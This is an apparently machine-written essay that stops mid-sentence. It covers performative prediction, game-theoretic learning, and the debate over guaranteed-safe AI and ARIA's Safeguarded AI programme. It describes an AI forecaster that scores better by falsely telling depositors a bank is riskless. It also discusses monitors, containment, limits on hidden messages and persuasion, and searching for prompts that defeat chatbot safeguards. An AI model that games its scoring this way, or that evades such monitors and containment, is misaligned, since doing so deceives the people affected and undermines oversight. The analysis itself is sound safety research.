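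Suppose unemployment, in per cent, is 5 − 0.5(π − πₑ), where π is inflation and πₑ is the inflation that people expect. For years inflation has varied around 2%, and people have expected 2%. An economist finds that an equation in which each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment fits the data perfectly, and predicts that permanent inflation of 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. But once the policy is in place, people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

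Expected inflation in an economic model is like slowly ageing equipment in a plant model. But a catalyst ages over months regardless of what its engineers announce, while an announcement can change inflation expectations the same day. A controller may therefore have no period in which it can treat those expectations as constant.

Many economists responded by modelling people's preferences and constraints, in the hope that these stay the same when policy changes. Such a model can predict behaviour under an untried policy. It would rely on stable preferences somewhat as a model of a tank relies on conserved quantities, but no law of nature keeps preferences constant.

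### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine-learning developers meet the same problem when they deploy a model, collect new data and retrain. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a general form. A model has parameters θ, and deploying it produces data with a distribution D(θ). The model is performatively stable if retraining on those data gives the same model back. (The letters θ and β now have different meanings from those in the tank equations.) Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

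- The sensitivity, L, is the most that the data can change per unit change in θ. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) can change when the data change.
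- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the error rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a small change in the data cannot move the best model far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = Lβ/γ. If ρ is less than 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. For the app that forecasts bridge traffic by minimising squared error, β and γ are equal and L is the size of the slope, so ρ is 0.5 in the first example and 1.5 in the second.

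In the lending simulation that Perdomo and colleagues built from real credit records, applicants can change some of their details, such as the number of open credit lines, but they incur a penalty for doing so. Their best response is to change each detail in proportion to the weight the lender gives it, and they change it more when the penalty is smaller. A small penalty therefore makes the sensitivity, L, high.

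Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is linear, so γ = 0, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small the sensitivity. The only stable model is θ = 0, which retraining never reaches unless it starts there.

The condition on sensitivity often fails in practice. Doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction near the threshold can cause a jump in the outcome. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to evidence of this from medicine, education and online search. In the simplest such case, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between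 1 and 0 indefinitely.

Even when stable models exist, they can be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy alone.) Computer scientists do not expect a fast method for this. The result holds even with squared error and a linear reaction. The second bridge example is easy only because it has a single unknown. With many parameters, a developer may need an exponential number of retraining rounds.

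One way around this result is to randomise. Farina and Perdomo show that however people react, some mixture of models is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the pooled data. In the threshold example, the forecaster can publish 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half. The outcomes are then 0 and 1 equally often, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have done almost no better. The number of deployments their algorithm needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of digits of accuracy, and they prove that in the worst case no method can do much better at high accuracy. They note that a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. The method also requires a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have.

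Another approach is to penalise large forecasts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, does not depend on the model, and that the rest is proportional to the forecast. With a large enough penalty, retraining converges however strong the feedback is. In the second bridge example, a suitable penalty amounts to publishing half of the last observed share. The forecasts settle at 0.357, but the actual share is 0.714. Hardt gives a formula that recovers the correct forecast of 0.5 from these numbers, provided that the reaction is linear and does not change over time. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that in general a stronger penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

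All these results assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But people remember previous forecasts and may stop trusting a forecaster who has been wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which new data also depend on previous data, so a stable situation requires both a stable model and a population that has stopped adapting. Several forecasters may also influence the same people. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of commuting times that depend on the advice of several navigation apps, and extends the use of mixtures to settings with several forecasters.

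### Accurate forecasts that steer the outcome

A forecaster whose forecasts affect events can reduce its errors either by predicting better or by making events more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that an event's chance of happening is p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast can match the event's actual chance. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a value just above it will be right on average, because the event then happens about half the time. But these forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss, and their mean squared error is about 0.25. Always publishing 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

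Some forecasts influence outcomes harmlessly, but an AI rewarded for accuracy can also learn to give false forecasts. Suppose the chance that a troubled bank fails is 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the probability of failure that an AI publishes. The honest forecast is 0.4, because publishing it makes the chance of failure 0.4. Its expected squared error is 0.24. If the AI publishes 0 instead, the chance of failure and the expected error both fall to 0.2. The AI therefore gets a better score for telling depositors that there is no risk when the risk is 20%. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* analyses this problem for an AI whose only output is forecasts. Proper scoring rules reward honesty when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, but here it can. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose a training procedure that treats the outcome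 as fixed, so that the AI gets no credit for influencing it. In the bank example, this would lead to the honest forecast of 0.4.

### Agents that model each other

In the examples so far, people react to a forecast by a fixed rule. Strategic agents also consider each other's likely actions. To predict such an agent, a modeller may have to predict what the agent believes about the modeller.

Game theorists study this with Bayesian learners, who start with a probability for each strategy that the other player might be using and update the probabilities as the game goes on. A strategy that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the other player does. For example, a learner might assume that the opponent is tossing a coin with some unknown bias when the opponent strictly alternates heads and tails. The learner will become more and more certain that the coin is fair and never notice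 that every move is predictable.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game learn to predict each other if each gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. They called this condition a grain of truth. When it holds, play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large set of strategies for which the condition can hold. This is hard because the best response to one's beliefs about a set of strategies is often not in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One set contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then always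 defect. A learner who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies will respond with another of them, so two such learners have a grain of truth. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside it.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that for many repeated games no set of strategies meets a certain combination of reasonable conditions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The players must learn to predict each other, and the set must always contain a nearly best response. The set must also survive simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions. Finally, for every strategy that randomises, the set must contain a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising strategy has a fair chance of making.

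In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both follow deterministic rules, they cannot both learn to predict each other, because the player who is about to lose would foresee it and switch, making the other's prediction wrong. Randomising would avoid this problem, but Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if the payoffs contain tiny random variations, one option almost always looks slightly better than the other, so a rational player will not randomise.

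Leike and colleagues found a set of strategies that works by using a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", and the program can itself call the oracle. This could lead to a contradiction, because a program could use the oracle to check which output is more likely, 1 or 0, and then produce the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p, and for this program it answers yes half the time. The set contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses to beliefs about the set. Nachbar's result does not apply to it because it contains randomised strategies that no deterministic member can imitate.

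This solution is hard to apply to real agents. A program can only approximate a reflective oracle. The program's answers eventually become as accurate as desired, but nobody can tell when they have. All the agents also need to share the same oracle, and the theorems give no useful limit on how long learning takes. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof.

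In an unknown environment where one wrong action can do permanent damage, an agent that maximises its expected reward may also avoid anything that looks dangerous and so never discover that its beliefs are mistaken. Leike and colleagues show that agents can overcome this problem by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But their theorem compares the agent's later performance with the best still possible from its current position. An agent can meet that standard after causing irreversible harm, so the result is a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

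### Random faults and deliberate attacks

An adversary is a strategic agent who wants the system to fail. Suppose a building has two intruder alarms, each of which misses 1% of intrusions. If their failures are independent, both alarms miss one intrusion in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If they share a power supply that is down 0.5% of the time, both miss at least 0.5% of intrusions, or fifty times as many. Engineers know to look for such common causes and can estimate how often they occur.

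An intruder who can cut the shared power supply defeats both alarms on every visit. The 0.01% figure may still be correct for ordinary events, but it does not apply to events someone chose because the alarms would miss them. Separate power supplies do not completely solve the problem. If an intruder can test different approaches on a copy of the system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both alarms, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 tries will work. People who search for prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards use much the same method.

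A designer can plan for random disturbances using the average harm, weighted by probability, but has to plan for the worst disturbance an adversary can cause, because the adversary may choose it. Some plant models already cover the worst case. The tank's concentration stayed between 0.8 and 1.33 kmol/m³ for any reaction rate in the stated range, so it would stay there even if an adversary chose the rate from moment to moment. The model doesn't cover an adversary who could pour in a different chemical.

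Some good defences don't depend on predicting the adversary. In matching pennies, a player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. Similarly, the forecasting algorithms that Perdomo builds on produce forecasts that stay correct on average even if an adversary chooses every outcome. The coin-tosser's guarantee holds as long as the opponent can only show heads or tails, but fails if the opponent finds a way to see the coin before choosing.

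### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to expect such surprises in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The claim about knowledge rests partly on logic, because a forecaster who could predict the full content of next year's discovery would already have made it.

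If Popper is right, the list of states in a model of human society can never be complete. A security engineer can include every known method of attack, but cannot write an equation for one that nobody has thought of. The engineer can set aside some probability for "something else", but would still not know what it would do or how much harm it would cause. A tank has less of this problem because its contents do not invent anything. Chemists may discover a new reaction, but it matters to the tank only if the necessary ingredients and conditions are present.

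Critics can accept the logical point and still argue that useful prediction is possible, because a forecaster may predict that a discovery will come, or what its effects will be, without knowing its content. An energy analyst can forecast that batteries will get cheaper without knowing which chemistry will lower the price. This kind of forecasting works better for gradual trends than for the single clever attack that a safety proof has to rule out.

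Another reply is that Popper's argument applies only to people who try to predict their own discoveries. A teacher who knows the proof of a theorem can often predict what a student will find. The difficulty returns if the system under study knows more than the people modelling it, who are then in the student's position.

A third objection is that a model can cover unknown actions without listing them, provided that it relies on limits that are real. The balance of mass in a vessel holds even for undiscovered reactions, because every chemical reaction preserves the number of atoms of each element. Similarly, a computer with no network connection or other way to communicate cannot send a message, whatever program it runs. A central dispute about guaranteed-safe AI is whether anyone can set useful limits on what people will do.

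### Why people are often predictable anyway

These results don't show that human behaviour is random. Morgenstern's argument fails when a forecaster can find the fixed point, and the theorems about retraining and learning give conditions under which prediction succeeds. If people pursue their goals consistently, a model can include their reactions to a forecast. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, argues on these grounds that individual actions can still be predicted probabilistically.

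Large groups can be easier to predict than their members. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 30% chance of travelling on a given day, and they decide independently. The expected number of travellers is 3,000, with a standard deviation of 46. But this precision depends heavily on independence. If each pair of decisions has a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because everyone sees the same news, the standard deviation rises to about 460. An AI system that advises millions of people could itself create such correlations.

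Aggregate behavior can also be steadier than people's stated opinions. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, Michael Dukakis led the polls at one point by 17 percentage points but lost by 8. Gelman and King contrast these swings with political scientists' success in forecasting election results in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*.

Institutions make individuals predictable too. Almost every driver in a country keeps to the same side of the road because everyone else does, and anyone who switched would risk a collision. This is a Nash equilibrium, and predicting it doesn't require a model of what each driver is thinking. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one a country will have, though a few minutes of watching traffic is enough to find out. An equilibrium can also change. Sweden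 moved its traffic from the left to the right one morning in September 1967. A model trained on decades of Swedish driving would have been wrong from then on, although anyone who had read the government's announcement could have predicted the change to the hour.

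## Whether a cautious model can cover people: the dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

A designer may be able to allow for everything people might do without predicting what they will do, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for guaranteed-safe AI. They doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and they point out that such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They would instead describe each person by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and have the verifier check the safety specification against every behaviour in the set. This is the same nondeterminism that represented the uncertain reaction rate in the stirred-tank example.

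A model of this kind is a sound overapproximation if, for any starting state and action, it allows every state that the real system could reach. If all the states the model allows are safe, then so are all the states the real system could reach, and the verifier can approve the action without knowing exactly what will happen. But the model may also allow dangerous states that the real system would never enter, and then the verifier may reject a harmless action. This happens more often as the model becomes more cautious, and in the extreme case the verifier rejects every action.

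### A tank with an unpredictable operator

A hypothetical water tank has a floor area of 5 m² and a height of 4 m. The inflow never exceeds 0.5 m³/min, and an operator may do anything to the outlet valve. An automatic safety interlock stops the inflow two minutes after the level reaches 3 m and keeps it off until the level falls below 3 m.

The level rises fastest when the outlet is shut, at 0.5/5 = 0.1 m per minute. If it starts at or below 3 m, it can rise by at most 0.2 m in two minutes, to 3.2 m, which leaves 0.8 m to spare. The proof holds for a careless operator and for a saboteur because it relies only on the mass balance, the limit on the inflow, a working interlock and no water entering through the outlet. It would fail if someone added water with a hose over the rim.

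The same model can't guarantee a different specification, such as keeping at least 1 m of water in the tank for a pump below it. The operator could leave the outlet open, so the model allows every level from 0 to 3.2 m. An engineer who can't predict the operator can still fix this with a narrower outlet pipe that passes at most 0.3 m³/min, so that the level falls by no more than 0.06 m per minute. If a refill of at least 0.4 m³/min starts within five minutes of the level dropping to 1.5 m, the level stays at or above 1.2 m however the operator uses the outlet.

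### An AI that sends messages

When the method is applied to an AI that sends messages to people, the model must allow for anything they might do in response. A reader may ignore a message, forward it to a million others or hurt someone after reading it. If the specification is that nobody comes to harm, every possible message has an outcome in the model that violates it, even a note about a library's opening hours. So does sending nothing, since people can hurt each other without an AI's involvement. The model is sound, but it implies only that anything may happen.

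Dalrymple's first thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme (2024) gives an example specification that solves part of this problem. It counts a harm only if the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, and it requires the probability of such a harm to be below 1 in 10,000. An AI that stays silent now passes, but one that sends the library's opening hours still fails, because the set of possible behaviours includes a reader who becomes violent only if he is told the hours. Although nobody expects to meet such a reader, the designer has to assume something about people to exclude him, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

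The assumption could be a number, for instance that at most one reader in 1,000 will act on medical advice without checking it. A survey might support that figure today. But the figure isn't physically fixed like the limit on the tank's outlet, and a persuasive AI could change it through the messages themselves.

Designers can also restrict the AI's answers instead of making assumptions about readers' minds. Ammann, who now directs the programme, suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of its own choosing and has almost no room for hidden messages or persuasion. If uniqueness is too strict, the designer can limit the number of acceptable answers. A free choice among 1,024 of them conveys ten bits. This approach works only for tasks whose correct answers someone can define formally, and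 a reader can still misuse a correct answer.

### The error budget

Any model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can take this into account. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, and a proof shows that the AI will meet its specification for n steps if the model is right. The AI should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

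(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 37% after 1,000 steps. If a step lasts one minute, 1,000 steps take less than 17 hours.

| Chance that the model is wrong in one step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These are lower bounds, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But the formula also requires the chance of an error to stay below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If the designer knows only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most 0.001, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error. The guaranteed probability after 1,000 steps is then zero.

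The designer also has to estimate ε. If the rules stay the same and errors are independent, 300,000 steps without an error give 95% confidence that ε is at most 1 in 100,000. At one step per minute, that takes about seven months, which is feasible for a tank with a level gauge but much harder for a population of readers. Their habits may change within seven months, and often nobody can observe whether the model was right about them. An adversary can also seek out the situations the model gets wrong, however rare in ordinary use.

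### Short horizons, monitors and backup controllers

Because the guarantee weakens with every step, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee for a 50-step period is 95%, but over 20 such periods, or 1,000 steps, it is again 37%. Short periods therefore help only if someone uses the breaks to compare the model with reality and correct it. Model predictive control benefits from short horizons in the same way.

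A runtime monitor continuously checks incoming data against the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative controller if they disagree. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how closely the springs match real rubber, but a monitor could detect when the ball stops behaving as predicted.

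A backup controller reduces what the designer has to prove. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system as long as a simpler backup could still keep the system safe. Suppose the water tank's advanced controller is a neural network that nobody understands, and the backup only closes the inlet, which takes two minutes. The level can rise by 0.2 m in that time, so the backup can keep the water from overflowing the 4 m rim if it starts when the level is at or below 3.8 m. Once a minute, a monitor checks whether two more minutes of the worst possible control could take the level above 3.8 m. If so, the backup takes over at the next step. This first happens when the level is between 3.6 and 3.7 m, so the backup starts at 3.8 m at most and the tank never overflows. The designer never has to verify the network over more than two steps.

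In a 2026 thesis, Ammann describes one form that the programme's physical applications could take, in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup have their combined behaviour certified. For the tank, this arrangement depends on the level gauge showing a problem while there is still time to act, and on closing the inlet always leading to a safe state. An AI that gives financial advice may have neither a timely warning nor a safe state to return to. A reader's losses may appear years later, and a backup that stops sending messages can't make readers forget the earlier ones.

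### Dickson's limitations and Ammann's response

Much of the written dispute dates from 2024 and early 2025. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs would not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Ammann replied to Dickson and other critics a few months later.

Dickson starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but nobody proved that the lander would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so flawless software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Ammann agrees that a guarantee is only about a model, but replies that the model can be true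 without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is useful if the specification allows anything up to 60.

Dickson and Ammann disagree more sharply about biology. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus is harmful, scientists would need to simulate its effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Ammann responds that a cautious check could be far smaller. It would reject the virus unless it could show that none of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, because overapproximation usually rules out some safe options.

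This answers the demand for a simulated body, though Ammann says the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. However, the check is sound only for the route to harm that it models. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. To rule out harm in general, a designer has to know that the list of routes is complete, and the biology of one route doesn't establish that.

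Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data to start such a simulation. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs complete initial data. The tank example supports her, since the 3.2 m limit holds for any position of the outlet valve. Her reply is less convincing for an AI that talks to people, because the missing data include their beliefs and intentions, and a model that leaves those open allows anything to happen.

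Dickson also objects on practical grounds that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that they require untampered hardware. Her 2026 thesis lists this among the programme's open problems.

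Dickson and Ammann largely agree about chatbots. Dickson asks how a developer could prove that an answer will not spread misinformation when the user might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The developer would not know whose minds to model. Ammann concedes that guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. The approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people whose differences don't average out.

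Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can test a written assumption and a monitor can watch for violations. But stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true, and a developer who has proved a theorem from it may trust it too much.

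The other reply is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough for someone to build an accurate model of it. This does not quite follow, because attack and defence require different knowledge. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while a proof that nobody can get in has to cover every window. The burglar can also adjust the plan along the way. And even if a powerful AI did have an excellent model of people, human auditors might not be able to read it.

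### Closed domains and open ones

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only moves the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds thought that effort would be better spent listing the possible threats directly and asking whether each is a real problem. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing program and works at the AI company Anthropic, but was speaking personally.

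Hatfield-Dodds later complained in a reply to Ammann that advocates present guaranteed-safe AI as suited to well-understood closed domains that exclude natural language when they discuss its feasibility, but say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they explain why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds added that the two claims often come from different people, and dismissed the idea that anyone could produce sound overapproximations that were not empty.

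The complaint identifies a real gap. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees largely because of highly capable general AI, but their examples of working models include aircraft controllers and medical-device software. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that may have dangerous abilities, including the ability to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann's plan mostly avoids needing one by keeping the AI in a secure container and releasing only outputs that pass a formal check. The plan is coherent, but it gives up most of the conversations people now use AI for.

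Ammann also argues that closed domains matter because a dangerous AI elsewhere would have fewer ways to cause a disaster if many narrow applications made power grids, software and other infrastructure secure. The guarantees would then reduce a risk they do not model. How much they reduce it depends on how many routes to disaster go through infrastructure, and an AI that works by persuading people may not need to break into anything.

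Hatfield-Dodds approves of runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a monitor has the same role in guaranteed-safe AI as a relief valve on a pressure vessel. Engineers calculate the highest pressure the vessel should reach, but still fit the valve in case one of their assumptions is false. Using a monitor does imply that the guarantee depends on the model being right, which a casual reader might not realise.

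### Omohundro's case for designing systems around proofs

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, thinks the critics have misread the proposal. He agrees that nobody can take an arbitrary system and prove it safe, so he thinks engineers should design systems so that proofs are possible. For example, nobody can predict how long some searches will take, but a programmer can set a time limit and provide a safe fallback for when it expires. The program's running time then has a provable limit.

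The same approach applies to machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds had objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, so the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else, without judging whether a sequence is safe. This replaces an intractable biological model with a simple comparison. The board can still make mistakes, but people can examine its list, and a rogue AI can't persuade the machine to depart from it.

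Omohundro's more ambitious claims are harder to defend. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem as showing that any safety property a system really has also has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every possible situation that satisfies the axioms. Suppose the water tank never runs dry because its operators happen to be careful. The property holds for the life of the tank, but it can't be proved from a model in which operators may do anything. The designer could prove it only by adding an axiom about careful operators.

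Omohundro recognises that axioms can be risky. Cryptographers often assume that certain calculations are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, and build proofs on that assumption. If it is false, everything that depends on it loses its guarantee. He recommends keeping such assumptions few and standardised so that many people can test them. It is hard to see which assumptions about human behaviour could play this role, because a mathematical assumption stays the same while experts attack it for decades, whereas people may change their behaviour in response to being tested.

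A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that even software can lack a usable model of its surroundings. A programmer might prove that a program always does what its designers want, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never harm anything else, for instance by sending a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered bug in someone's database server. The proof would have to cover every way other systems could fail. People are even harder to model, because these systems are at least, in principle, made of exact, repeatable code.

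Omohundro says the main aims are "much more mundane", such as proving that a computation was accurate, that a component has the history its seller claims, or that a cryptographic key can't leak. These proofs don't require a model of human motives. But he also wants proofs that social mechanisms are not vulnerable to manipulation. Those would require some bound on how people might respond to an AI, and he has not yet shown how to set one.

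### Worden's probabilistic alternative

Worden regards building a world model that includes human society as a daunting research challenge, because it would need a theory of society. Physicists can say fairly precisely where a theory applies. Newton's mechanics, for example, works at speeds far below that of light. A good physical theory also explains a great deal of data with few assumptions, and usually predicts what will happen and how uncertain the prediction is. In history, psychology and economics, it is typically less clear where a theory applies, and the evidence for it is weaker. Even a successful theory of society might imply that people are unpredictable.

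He does see a partial solution in probabilities. A designer could combine many modest theories of human behaviour, each allowing for a wide range of outcomes, and block any action whose estimated risk is too high. If the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm, the AI may send a message whose estimated risk ranges from 0.1% to 0.5% across the theories, but a cautious system blocks one whose estimates range from 0.1% to 20%. This approach is more useful than a model in which anything may happen, because it can distinguish an opening-hours notice from instructions for making a weapon.

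The drawback is that the model is no longer guaranteed to include everything. Its safety depends on whether its probabilities are spread widely enough, and, as with the grain-of-truth condition in game theory, data can't correct a model that gives no probability to what someone actually does. Even when the prediction is good, the right response can be unclear. Worden gives the example of users who believe that a chatbot has feelings, as many do. A world model might detect this belief, but he doesn't know what it should do in response, except in clear cases such as a user in a dangerous state of mind. He adds that companies may not want a safeguard that spoils an illusion their customers enjoy.

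### Cheaper proofs and the remaining problem

When Dickson wrote, proofs took a lot of work, and he expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. Tegmark (2025) later reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. His team also had AI systems write programs with proofs of correctness. The systems succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and in 27% in Lean, a more general proof language. The program that checks the result can be as short as 300 lines. By late 2026, AI systems were solving open research problems in mathematics and producing proofs that a computer could check.

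Proofs that take little time and computing power make several parts of guaranteed-safe AI more practical. Engineers can use more detailed plant models, and a verifier can reapprove a controller every few minutes instead of once a year. An AI can also search for surprising consequences of a specification and show them to the people who wrote it. But the proof that the tank stays below 3.2 m takes only a few lines, and even a perfect theorem prover would find no useful bound for the AI that sends messages, because the premises don't imply one.

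AI may also help write the models. Dalrymple's first thesis described AI systems that would suggest changes to a shared model after reading scientific papers or talking to experts, with people reviewing every change. Ammann warns against automating the work completely, since an untrustworthy AI could then introduce errors into the model meant to contain it. But human review becomes the bottleneck if AI systems write models far faster than people can audit them. And some facts about how people will react to a new technology don't exist until people have encountered it.

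### What the Safeguarded AI programme chose to model

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest practical test of these ideas described here. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned to demonstrate an AI "gatekeeper" in at least one narrow domain. The gatekeeper would let another AI act only with a proof that it would stay within agreed safety limits. His candidate domains included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile-phone networks. He contrasted business uses where reliability is essential with entertainment, media, advertising and sales, which are largely about influencing people.

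These domains did involve people to some extent. One aim was to connect models of different fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for electricity in a grid model. ARIA also funded more than 20 projects on the underlying theory, which it says should make it possible to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications.

The thesis also explained how narrow demonstrations might reduce the risks from general AI. If researchers came to agree that gatekeepers were workable, AI developers around the world might agree to use their most powerful systems only in this way. Dalrymple analysed this as a game and concluded that such an agreement could be stable, but only if the safe route took less than about 15 years and delivered more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. The programme's answer to the gap between closed and open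 domains therefore depended on international cooperation as well as mathematics.

ARIA (2024) offered ten teams £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned to spend another £8.4 million on a second. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A supply chain is a good intermediate case because stocks of medicine follow a balance much like water in a tank, but the orders come from people.

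ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase of the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA that it would probably have chosen none of the applicants anyway. He also broadened the goal from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of physical applications, although the first-phase projects continued to their planned end. ARIA said it had originally aimed to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong. Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director, and ARIA invited proposals for security-critical software.

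In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann explains that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason is that models of grids or supply chains had failed, so the change is not evidence against plant models. It is also not evidence that cautious models work where people are involved, because ARIA cancelled the phase that would have taken the physical applications further. But the theory of how narrow guarantees would make general AI safe relied on the agreement that Ammann now thinks unlikely, so it has lost one of its main supports.

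Cybersecurity has practical advantages as a first target. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Software is also easier to model than a supply chain. Everything that reaches a firewall is a string of bits, so a proof can cover all possible inputs, including those an attacker has not invented yet. The proof would not cover an employee who gives the attacker a password. ARIA's 2026 call funds some teams to build and verify critical components and others to carry out adversarial evaluation.

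## Experiments on predicting plants and predicting people

In a simulator, a researcher can change one condition, leave everything else as it was and measure how much worse the predictions become. Experiments on people rarely allow that much control, but they can show how far a model improves on a simple guess. A common measure of the improvement is

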